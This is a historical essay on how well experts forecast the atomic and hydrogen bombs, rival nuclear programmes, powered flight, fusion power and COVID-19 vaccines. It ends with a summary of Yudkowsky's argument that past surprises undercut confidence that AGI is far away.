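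The same phrase appears in the committee's report of 6 November 1941, this time about the bomb. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) said that a time estimate could be made "only very roughly", but that with "all possible effort" one might expect bombs "in significant quantity within three or four years". The first test came three years and eight months later, in July 1945. Whether the forecast was fully correct depends on what counts as a significant quantity. The United States had exploded three bombs by the end of that summer, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, expected about a dozen to be more or less ready by the end of the year.

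The committee estimated that the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the real plants cost at least $870 million. The committee also said that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kg of uranium-235, and the true figure fell inside that range. It argued that the exact size hardly mattered because a heavier bomb would also do more damage. That was reasonable for deciding whether to go ahead, but less helpful for a budget, because every extra kilogram required more plant capacity.

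On 15 December 1942, two weeks after the Chicago reactor started, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, sent the country's leaders a fuller forecast. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), he put the cost at about $400 million and expected production to start "about the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945". The project eventually cost about $2 billion, and the first test took place on 16 July 1945.

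Those dates come from the summary. In the body of the report Bush gave three graded chances of producing a bomb a month:

- before June 1944: "an extremely small one";
- before January 1945: "somewhat better";
- by the middle of 1945: "good".

The summary implied that a bomb would be ready around New Year, but page 11 implied that New Year was rather unlikely and the following summer reasonably likely, which is closer to what happened. Both forecasts depended on the highest priority for materials and staff, and without it Bush called the date "absolutely impossible to predict". He also wrote that nobody could estimate the exact amount of money needed "even approximately".

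### The odds on a hydrogen bomb

The next estimate concerned the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to build one as fast as possible. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, and six of them wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced". The committee nevertheless thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". President Truman ordered the work in January 1950, and the first full-scale test took place on 1 November 1952,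 almost exactly three years after the meeting.

Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support his moral objections. The physicist Herbert York replies in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee could hardly have been more positive, given what anyone knew in 1949. Estimates from the other side of the debate support York's view. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Lewis Strauss urged building the bomb and gave it "better than a 50-50 chance" of being feasible. He included no date, so his forecast was less bold than the opponents'. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) also gave better than even odds, with development probably taking at least three years.

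One success cannot show that "better than even" was well calibrated. But the committee sensibly forecast only that some design would work, and declined to put odds on any particular one. The favourite design of 1949 turned out not to work, and physicists found a workable one in 1951.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perrin, May 1939 | Critical mass of 13 to 44 tons | The Hiroshima bomb held 50 to 60 kg of uranium-235 |
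| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Critical mass of about a pound; cost "not prohibitive" | As above; the whole project cost about $2 billion |
| MAUD committee, July 1941 | Material for a bomb by the end of 1943; plant for $20 million | Enough material by August 1945; plants for at least $870 million |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Bombs within three or four years; separation plant for $50–100 million | First test after three years and eight months; plants for at least $870 million |
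| Bush, December 1942 | Production around the turn of 1944–45; $400 million in all | First test in July 1945; about $2 billion |
| General Advisory Committee, October 1949 | Better than even chance of a hydrogen bomb within five years | First test after three years |

### Why the dates held and the costs did not

From November 1941 onwards, the official estimates of the date were good, but the estimates of the cost were too low by a factor of five or more. The two are connected, because managers who must meet a date and have an almost unlimited budget can pay to get round a delay, so the project exceeds its estimated cost instead of finishing late.

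Bush budgeted $150 million for a diffusion plant, $100 million for a set of plutonium reactors and $10 million for a small electromagnetic separation plant. His reviewing engineers thought diffusion had the best chance of success and the electromagnetic method was impractical at its current output. Diffusion then ran into trouble, and the plant received its first gas only in January 1945. By then the Army had built a huge electromagnetic plant. On Ord's figures, it took about a quarter of the whole budget, or roughly $450 million including running costs, which accounts for nearly a third of the overspend. In mid-1944 the Army also began a third separation plant, which was not in Bush's plan, and engineers learned to pass uranium through the plants in turn.

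Wellerstein told Grace that Bush's good timing was "something of a coincidence", because the project did not go quite as Bush had expected. Ord gives the planners more credit. He notes that the uranium and plutonium bombs posed entirely different problems, yet the Americans dropped them within three days of each other after three years of work. He thinks this was partly chance and partly accurate timetabling, helped by money that managers could move to whichever bomb was falling behind.

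The three-day gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depended on when the air force flew its missions. The first plutonium device had already exploded three weeks before Hiroshima. The plutonium work also involved luck. Plutonium turned out to need a much more difficult kind of bomb than the planners had assumed, and Los Alamos happened to have begun considering one before anyone discovered the problem. Ord suspects that an earlier warning might have led the Americans to abandon plutonium.

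Spending probably explains why the bomb was not years late, since it paid for several routes to a bomb and no single failure could stop the project. It cannot explain why the error was only about six months, and Wellerstein seems right to attribute that partly to luck. The American pace was also unusual. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, no country has built its first bomb faster in the almost 80 years since.

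### Estimates of the German bomb

Bush could move money and people to help make his forecast come true. The Allies had no such control over their rivals and knew little about them.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. On 22 June Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans planned to have their own. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and had started earlier. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

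Germany gave up on the bomb in the same month. The army had decided to withdraw from the research earlier that year, and in June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. He later recalled that the physicists had told him to expect nothing for three or four years. The Academy committee had given the American government the same figure seven months earlier, and the Americans took it as a reason to hurry.

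Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the German bomb programme never started, so it cannot be said to have failed. They cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the wartime nuclear budget, whereas the V-2 rocket, which Speer backed instead, cost about 2 billion. They also work out the most favourable case for Germany, using the American Manhattan Project as a guide. A uranium bomb was out of reach, but a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if an aggressive programme had begun by about mid-1940. By their reckoning, Compton's date of 1943 was too early even in this case.

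The Allies corrected the mistake slowly. By December 1942 Bush thought a German bomb in 1943 highly improbable, though he allowed that Germany might be six months or a year ahead overall. He called such comparisons "nearly pure speculation". British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress, because it could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of large factories. In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to accept this as final while any contrary evidence remained unexplained. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American mission that followed the troops into Europe, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

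Groves was applying the rule that Rabi had put to Fermi in 1939, that even a small probability matters if the outcome could kill you. The rule is a sensible way to decide what to do, but it makes Groves's statements a poor guide to how likely he thought a German bomb was. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, who could use it to justify nearly anything he wanted for the project.

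#### The Farm Hall recordings

After Germany's defeat the British held ten leading German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. During his internment he also described a conversation from about a year before, when the American bomb was still about a year away. A German Foreign Office official had asked him about a rumour that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. *Heisenberg's Dresden story* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes the transcript, in which he recalled dismissing the possibility "with complete conviction".

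The German physicists had therefore underestimated the Americans as badly as Compton had overestimated the Germans. The reasons for the Germans' mistake are disputed. Wellerstein holds that they knew of the same possibilities as the Americans at the same time, but expected the work to be harder and riskier than the Americans did. Popp and colleagues think that the Germans never understood how a bomb would work, and that nobody in Germany did the calculation that took Frisch and Peierls a few days. Heisenberg claimed at Farm Hall that he had "always known" about fast neutrons, but he did not say since when. The historian Mark Walker attributes Heisenberg's mistakes that evening to temporary confusion.

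The recordings are good evidence that the men were surprised, because they did not know anyone was listening. They are weaker evidence of what Heisenberg understood in 1942. If Popp and colleagues are right, the Germans thought the bomb was far off partly because they had never done the calculation that made it look near.

### Estimates of the Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and the Americans knew how they had built theirs. The remaining question was how long the Soviet Union would take to build one. The historian Michael Gordin has collected the estimates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

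| Who and when | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department, September 1945 | Three years for the science and five for the industry with a major effort; seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | One to six years late |
| Groves, to the House, October 1945 | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort and secrecy | 1 to 16 years late |
| Groves, to the Senate, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter" | 11 to 16 years late |
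| Leo Szilard, October 1945 | Perhaps six years | Two years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | Perhaps two years | Nearly two years early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | Five years | About two years late |
| Oppenheimer, April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | The test came 16 months later |
| Compton, May 1948 | At least four years, and perhaps not before 1970 | At least two and a half years late |
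| CIA, September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | Ten months late at the earliest, nearly four years at the probable date |

Each of Groves's three answers had its own condition, so they are less inconsistent than they look. The highest estimate assumed complete secrecy, and he thought a country willing to be careless about security could go much faster. But the Soviets kept their programme secret from the Americans and still needed less than four years after his Senate testimony. When Oppenheimer was confronted with his letter at a hearing in 1954, he said it "was a bad guess."

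York remembers the scientists as more accurate. He writes that at the end of the war most American atomic scientists expected the Soviets to need four or five years to build a bomb, and that the gap between the two countries' first tests was four years and six weeks. He names none of these scientists, and the physicists in Gordin's collection gave later dates. York may be right about the majority, but people tend to remember predictions as more accurate than they were once they know the outcome.

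A 1948 American paper, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". According to the CIA's own later history, its analysts repeated the forecast in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, then argued that they had been wrong by only "a few months", as the National Security Archive records. He was measuring from mid-1950, but the analysts had given that as the earliest possible date, so the test fell outside their whole range. That was a much larger mistake than missing a best guess by a few months.

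Better intelligence did not fix this. In 1949 an American interagency group, the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, had proof that the Soviets were starting large-scale production of heavy water, which can be used instead of graphite as a reactor's moderator. It calculated that if the Soviets relied only on heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The calculation may have been sound, but the Soviets made the plutonium for their first bomb in a graphite reactor.

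#### Gordin's explanations

Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates were closer to the truth. Groves knew, as most of the others did not, that the Americans and their allies had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war saw no reason to expect them to be slow. Secrecy kept anyone from combining this information. The armed services also had interests of their own. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy expected it late.

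The pattern is real but rests on few cases. Bethe was hardly an outsider, since he had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and the CIA, which knew less about the bomb than he did, was further from the truth. Groves may have differed from Bethe as much because of his profession as his access, since he built factories and thought they were the hard part.

Gordin says that the obstacles Groves named, above all the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry, did slow the Soviets most. But Groves failed to allow for Stalin's power to give the bomb priority even in a ruined economy. The physicists' estimates were closer, though they had not foreseen this either.

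Gordin's second explanation is that hardly anyone defined "having the bomb". It could mean understanding the physics, running a reactor, testing a device or owning a stockpile, and these could be years apart. People who agreed on "five years" might have had different events in mind, and their agreement made the figure look more reliable than it was. Gordin sees the same problem in forecasts of AI, where companies now keep the secrets.

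He also argues that "five years" never got shorter, and came to mean five years from whenever someone said it. This describes the general conversation better than the CIA's estimates, which kept mid-1953 as the probable date from July 1948 until the week of the test. The CIA's analysts let the interval shrink as time passed, but their date was wrong and they didn't change it in response to anything they learned.

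Gordin pays too little attention to spying. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project had passed on detailed plans, and Gordin notes that none of the estimates explicitly allowed for this. Ord reports that historians often credit espionage with saving the Soviets one or two years. By that estimate, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spying, close to what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had predicted. They may have judged Soviet science and industry quite well and missed only the stolen documents.

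#### The second Soviet surprise

American officials also judged how soon the Soviets could have a hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the majority of the General Advisory Committee wrote that it was "by no means certain that the Russians will produce one within a decade". The Atomic Energy Commission thought that the Soviets could probably build one in about the same time as the Americans. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, and the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes the timing as another shock to the United States. Ord notes that most of the energy in that test came from fission and that the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb followed in 1955. Either date fits the Commission's estimate better than the committee's doubts.

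The Commission assumed that a rival would take about as long as the United States. This rule would also have worked well for the atomic bomb in 1945. The Americans had needed just under three years from their major commitment to their first test, and the Soviets expanded their own programme immediately after Hiroshima, so the rule would have predicted a Soviet bomb in mid-1948. That is a little over a year too early, but closer than any of the single best guesses in the table. However, Compton used the same rule in 1942 and wrongly predicted German bombs in 1943, because the rule assumes that the rival has decided to build a bomb.

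## Case histories from flight, fusion and vaccines

War and secrecy shaped most of the misjudgements about the atomic bomb, but other breakthroughs have different histories. Powered flight and the COVID-19 vaccines came sooner than leading experts expected. Fusion power has still not arrived, decades after the first dates scientists gave for it.

### Flight: Wilbur Wright's fifty years

On 5 November 1908 Wilbur Wright accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France in Paris. In the version of his speech in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". They flew two years later, and Wilbur said he had "refrained from all prediction" ever since. Quotewise's English version differs slightly but gives the same number.

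The famous remark is therefore a story that Wilbur told at his own expense seven years later. He also told another version, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, in which he predicted that people would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". Wilbur was 34 in the summer of 1901 and Orville was turning 30, so "fifty years" and "our lifetime" mean nearly the same thing. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, which seems to be an exaggeration that developed as the story was retold.

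In July 1901 the Wright brothers took a new, larger glider to the dunes of North Carolina, where it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated and sometimes swung the wrong way in a turn. Their best glide covered 389 feet. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, assured them that nobody had done better. But when Wilbur thought about the time and money they had spent and how much they still had to do, he considered the experiments a failure.

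His gloom didn't last. According to the timeline in *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*, the brothers left camp on 20 August, Wilbur lectured to engineers in Chicago on 18 September, and they were testing wing shapes by October. He probably wouldn't have gone back to work so quickly if he had firmly expected to wait fifty years, so the remark is better evidence of his mood at the time than of a considered forecast.

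#### What the wind tunnel changed

To predict a glider's lift, the Wrights used a standard formula:

lift = k × S × V² × C

Here S is the area of the wings, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k measures how hard moving air presses on a surface. Engineers had long used a value of about 0.0054 for k. The Wrights worked out a value of about 0.0033 from their own glides, so calculations using the old value overestimated lift by more than 60%.

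Correcting that error lowers the calculated lift only to about 61% of the original figure, so the error cannot explain all of the missing two-thirds. Much of the remaining shortfall probably came from C, which the brothers had taken from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. He had measured wings of a different shape.

In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a six-foot wind tunnel and tried as many as 200 model wings, 38 of them in detail, on balances made partly from bicycle spokes. They found that long, narrow wings gave much more lift for the same drag. Their 1902 glider used these results and made between 700 and 1,000 glides. They fixed the turning problem with a movable rudder. They could now calculate how much power an aeroplane needed, which was modest, and their mechanic built a 12-horsepower engine in six weeks.

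O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not* quotes the brothers' biographer Fred Kelly, who reports that Orville, looking back long afterwards, found it encouraging that earlier data were unreliable, because it meant that "more knowledge was needed, rather than that flight was impossible". In August 1901 the same poor lift had looked like a reason to give up.

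The Wrights did not publish their tables, so anyone else who judged the prospects of flight in autumn 1903 was working with worse numbers. When Wilbur lectured in Chicago again that June, he described the 1902 glides but avoided mentioning plans for an engine.

#### Newcomb and the *New York Times*

Simon Newcomb, the astronomer whom Clarke accused of a failure of nerve, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in September 1901, within weeks of Wilbur Wright's bad summer. He argued that a flying machine would need "some new metal or some new force" to carry a man. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the first successful machine would be the smallest possible, made by a watchmaker, and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

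Newcomb's geometry is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed. A machine with doubled dimensions can carry its load by flying about 1.4 times as fast. If its wings are equally efficient, it then needs about 1.4 times as much engine power per pound. Newcomb assumed steam engines, but petrol engines were already light enough to overcome this handicap.

He also imagined the wing as a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh close to a ton, but no sheet that thin is stiff. The Wrights relied on structure for stiffness, bracing two wings of spruce and muslin with struts and wires, as in a bridge.

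Newcomb refused to answer with a plain "no" because he expected readers to remind him of earlier philosophers who had wrongly called things impossible. Clarke's summary, that Newcomb claimed to prove flight impossible, is therefore a little unfair. But the Wrights flew with known materials, so the condition Newcomb set was wrong. Rutherford's conditional dismissal held up better.

In a second article, on 22 October 1903, Newcomb asked how an aviator could ever land. "Once he stops he falls a dead mass," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). He has less excuse here, because glider pilots had been landing without engines for years and their flights were public knowledge. Yet in the same article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it quite likely that the new century would reveal natural forces that could carry people between continents faster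 than a bird. He was hopeful about scientific discovery but not about engineering, and eight weeks later the Wrights flew without any new force.

The *New York Times* had gone further two weeks before, after a machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on 7 October. The editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The writer reached this figure by comparing engineering with the evolution of birds, and it is plainly a joke at Langley's expense. The serious argument was that Langley's equations were probably sound but no workshop could build accurately enough to match them.

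Wilbur Wright, then in camp with a nearly finished aeroplane, read the news differently. He wrote to Octave Chanute that Langley had "had his fling, and failed" and that it was now the brothers' turn (Wright, 1903). Langley's machine crashed again on 8 December. According to *American Heritage*, the *Times* then urged him to stop wasting his time, days before the Wrights flew on 17 December.

It is harder to say what most people expected, because nobody surveyed them. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* quotes Orville's recollection that flight "was generally looked upon as an impossibility". But according to a University of Houston broadcast, the historian Roger Bilstein found great confidence around 1900 that aeroplanes were inevitable. These accounts could both be true if people expected aeroplanes eventually but not soon.

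#### Doubts until 1908

The first flight lasted 12 seconds. By October 1905 the Wright brothers could circle a field near Dayton, Ohio, for 38 minutes, but hardly anyone knew. Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, called it "a perfect marvel" that they had kept it out of the newspapers so long. The brothers wanted to sell the machine before anyone copied it. In another letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur worried less about the price than about "overcoming incredulity without showing so much of the machine" that buyers would think it easy to duplicate.

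Most French aviators went on doubting that the Wright brothers had flown, although good evidence was available to anyone who looked. *Wilbur Wright in France 1908-09* (2017), a blog of translated press summaries, reports that the French journal *L'Aérophile* printed the names of 17 witnesses in January 1906. A French reporter and an American visitor sent by a member of the Aéro Club had both gone to Dayton and questioned local farmers, and the journal's editors found it increasingly difficult to disagree with them.

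Sceptics had some reason to doubt the Wrights, two bicycle makers who claimed to have beaten everyone in Europe but would not show their machine. Other inventors' failures also counted against them. Wright (1908), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, complained that the troubles of the French experimenters were making army officials doubt "the practicability of any aeroplane". But a sceptic could have settled the matter with a trip to Dayton, which would have cost little compared with the value of a working aeroplane.

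In May 1908 the Wright brothers flew in front of reporters in North Carolina, and *Scientific American* announced that there could be "no further doubt", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. On 8 August, before Wilbur flew at a racecourse near Le Mans, Ernest Archdeacon, a prominent member of the Aéro Club, explained to his neighbours in the grandstand why the machine could not fly well, according to Dayton History Books. Wilbur then made two easy circuits in under two minutes.

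The Wrights also had to judge how far behind their rivals were. Archdeacon and others had promised that France would surpass the brothers within three months. About two years later, Wilbur pointed out in another letter (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*) that this had not happened. He stood by his own prediction that an independent solution would take at least five years. Like Groves in 1945, he had secret knowledge and expected a long lead. Henry Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in France in January 1908, and Louis Blériot crossed the Channel in July 1909. Whether these flights refute Wilbur's prediction depends on what counts as independent, because Chanute had lectured in France about the Wrights' gliders in 1903.

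### Fusion: always thirty years away

Fusion joins light nuclei, as in the sun. Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so engineers must heat the fuel to more than a hundred million degrees. This turns it into a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, which they then have to keep from cooling down or flying apart.

Physicists measure progress with the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time. The last of these is roughly how long the plasma holds its heat. A dense plasma can succeed with a short confinement time, and a thin one needs a long time. In a magnetic machine, deuterium and tritium heat themselves without outside help at a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹, in the usual units. For example, 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre at 15 keV (about 170 million degrees) would have to hold their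 heat for two seconds:

10²⁰ × 15 × 2 = 3 × 10²¹.

Tokamaks hold plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. From around 1970 to the mid-1990s, their best triple product doubled about every two years. In 1996 the Japanese machine JT-60U, using deuterium alone, reached roughly half the value needed for ignition. That record stood for more than 25 years, although anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected ignition before 2000.

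The next step required a much larger machine, ITER, which governments did not agree to build in France until 2006. They planned to start it up in 2016. In 2024 its managers set new dates of 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for deuterium–tritium operation. The trend had depended on funding for each new machine, and nobody funded the next one for a long time.

#### Testing the saying

Some of the best-known dated forecasts are these:

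| When and who | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1955, Homi Bhabha, Indian physicist | A method of controlled fusion within two decades | 20 |
| 1976, US government plan | A demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget | 14 to 29 |
| 1980, US Congress | A demonstration plant around 2000 | 20 |
| 2019, British government | A prototype power plant by 2040 | 21 |

The forecasts in this list usually put fusion about twenty years away, not thirty. Four well-known examples are too few to establish an average, and a full collection of dated statements might give another figure. But the predicted wait did not shrink between 1955 and 2019, much as forecasts of a Soviet bomb kept putting it five years away.

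These forecasts also concern different things. Bhabha predicted a method, which might mean a successful experiment, while the others concern power plants. The 1976 plan is the most interesting because it gave a separate date for each level of spending, and at the lowest level no plant would ever be built. By the 1990s the United States was spending even less than that. The early dates were therefore never tested, and the planners can't claim that money would have made them come true. Overconfidence about the physics also played a part. In 1958 John Cockcroft, who had helped to split lithium in 1932, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons from a British machine called ZETA came from fusion in a hot plasma. His laboratory withdrew the claim within months.

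#### The ignition target

Another way to produce fusion is to squeeze the fuel so hard that it fuses before it flies apart. The US National Ignition Facility in California does this with lasers. Its managers aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012, a goal that computer simulations supported. The best shots at that time released a few thousand joules of fusion energy, well under 1% of the energy in the laser light.

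On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility produced 3.15 million joules of fusion energy from 2.05 million joules of laser light, ten years after its target date. The people who missed the target had complete access to the data and one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, but their simulations had left out or underestimated flaws in the real capsules and implosions.

The 2022 fusion experiment met the usual criterion of releasing more energy than the lasers delivered. It did not produce net power, because the lasers drew about 300 million joules from the grid and the fusion released only about 1% of that.

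Private companies have set earlier dates than governments. In 2023 Helion contracted to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems said in 2024 that it would have a power plant running in Virginia in the early 2030s, although it had already delayed its target for producing net energy in its test machine, SPARC, from 2025 to 2027. Companies that need investors have a reason to name early dates. But new superconductors also allow stronger magnets than earlier forecasters could count on. Doubling the magnetic field can raise the fusion power from a given volume of plasma up to sixteenfold, so past failures are an imperfect guide to these plans.

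### Vaccines: earlier than the earliest date

In late June 2020 a team at McGill University in Montreal asked vaccine experts when a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, had answers from 28 people with a median of 25 years' experience. Twenty worked in Canada and twenty in universities. For each of three milestones, the experts gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date. McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* lists the typical answers:

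| Milestone | Best guess | Soonest | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | March 2021 | December 2020 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| Vaccine available to people at highest risk in the US or Canada | March–April 2021 | February 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public there | September–October 2021 | June 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021 in the US |

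Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December 2020, Canada on 9 December and the United States on 11 December. Every milestone came before the soonest date the experts typically gave. Their best guesses of the time from the survey to each milestone were about 1.6 to 2 times the actual time. These early arrivals are closer to one surprise than three, though, because an early trial result brings forward everything after it.

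The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, and a 30% chance that the first widely used vaccine would later carry the American regulator's strongest safety warning. Neither happened. If the two risks were independent, the experts' estimates implied a 42% chance of avoiding both, so the estimates may have been reasonable.

In *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) asked about 2,000 ordinary Americans and Canadians the same questions as the experts. The median guesses for when a vaccine would be publicly available were August and September 2021, slightly earlier than the experts'. About 38% of the public's answers fell before the experts' soonest date, and a vaccine did arrive before then. That 38% includes people who thought a vaccine was already available,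 so it overstates the public's foresight.

McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, built a model from expert interviews. The model gave a 50% chance that a strict regulator would approve a vaccine by the end of April 2021, and an 85% chance by the end of that year. If emergency authorisation counts as approval, the first vaccine was approved almost five months before the earlier date. Full American approval came in August 2021, between the two dates.

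Their forecast of manufacturing was much worse. They thought it would probably take more than a year after approval to make enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical staff. By early February 2021 health services had already given 100 million doses, enough to give each of those staff two.

#### What the averages left out

Some doctors were more pessimistic than the vaccine specialists. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey from 2020, 23% of physicians thought that no useful vaccine would ever come. Earlier vaccines gave some grounds for pessimism. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a review from August 2020, puts development time at 15 years for the rotavirus vaccine and 28 for influenza, and calls the promised 12 to 18 months "highly optimistic". Even the hurried Ebola vaccine had taken five years, according to *Fighting the War Against COVID-19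 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine*.

Kane's experts had already discounted most of that history, since their best guess put a vaccine for high-risk people only nine months away, but they still gave it too much weight.

The averages measure how long past developers took, including the time they spent looking for money, waiting for one trial to finish before planning the next, and building a factory once they knew the product worked. In 2020 companies overlapped these steps, and governments paid for production before anyone knew the results. Researchers had also studied the related SARS and MERS viruses for years, so they knew which protein to target. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease, which happened quickly during the autumn wave of infections.

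Failure rates were equally easy to misread. On the figures in the August 2020 review, only about one candidate in ten gets from its first human trial to approval. *From Bench to the Clinic* gives about one in three for infectious-disease vaccines, so even the base rate depends on what else goes into the set. But the world needed only one success. By Kane and colleagues' count, 22 candidates were in human trials when the survey took place. At one chance in ten each, and if they failed independently, the chance of at least one success was

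1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

The real chance was probably lower, because many candidates targeted the same viral protein and could have failed together. Successive HIV vaccines have failed in this way.

### Why the errors ran in different directions

With only three cases and several possible causes, almost any explanation can be made to fit. The differences between the cases still suggest some questions to ask about a forecast.

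None of the three technologies needed a discovery as surprising as fission. The Wrights lacked reliable measurements and a way to steer, and could get both in a bicycle shop. Fusion researchers knew the basic reaction before 1940, and the hydrogen bomb proved in 1952 that people could set it off. But they did not understand how hot plasma leaks heat and becomes unstable, and they could often learn this only by building the next expensive machine. Most of the tools for the vaccine existed, but it was unclear whether they would work against this virus.

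Money helped most where people could work on several things at once. Governments could back many vaccines and build factories early, much as Groves had paid for several routes to a bomb. Fusion had fewer such shortcuts because engineers learned from each large machine how to design the next, though the 1976 planners clearly believed that more money would save years. In flight, an observer who tracked spending would have followed Langley, who had more than $50,000 from the government, and missed the Wrights, who spent less than $2,000 over more than three years, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*.

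Private data explain the mistakes about flight better than those about fusion or vaccines. From 1902 the Wrights had good reason to expect success soon, but outsiders did not. Fusion research has been largely open since 1958, yet the researchers themselves were repeatedly too hopeful. In the vaccine trials, even the companies' own scientists did not know who had received the vaccine until the first results came in, so before November 2020 nobody running the trials knew whether the vaccines worked, which was what forecasters most needed to know.

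## The argument from past surprises to AI

Several writers on AI retell the stories of Wright, Fermi and Rutherford to argue that nobody should feel sure AGI is far away. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. He was answering people who thought it was too early to start such work and seemed to expect that some future event would make it clear to everyone when to begin.

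The essay's argument comes down to six steps:

1. Even the people who achieve a breakthrough often think it is decades away a few years beforehand.
2. Everyone else knows less than the leading project does, so the breakthrough surprises them even more.
3. Experts who call AGI distant are mostly reporting how hard the work feels with today's tools, and the tools improve quickly.
4. No sign short of AGI itself will settle the matter, because people can always say that an impressive result only shows the task was easier than it looked.
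5. People who notice worrying signs hold back for fear of looking foolish, and only general agreement would free them to act.
6. That agreement will not come in time, so anyone who waits for it will start too late.

None of this implies that AGI is near. Yudkowsky grants that people who called flight decades away were often right. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is a poor guide to the date.

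Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. The average remaining wait is then always twenty years, even just before the breakthrough happens. A forecaster who understood the situation perfectly would still say "about twenty years" a few months before it arrived. Since even perfect judgement would produce some misses like this, the famous ones don't prove that experts judge badly.

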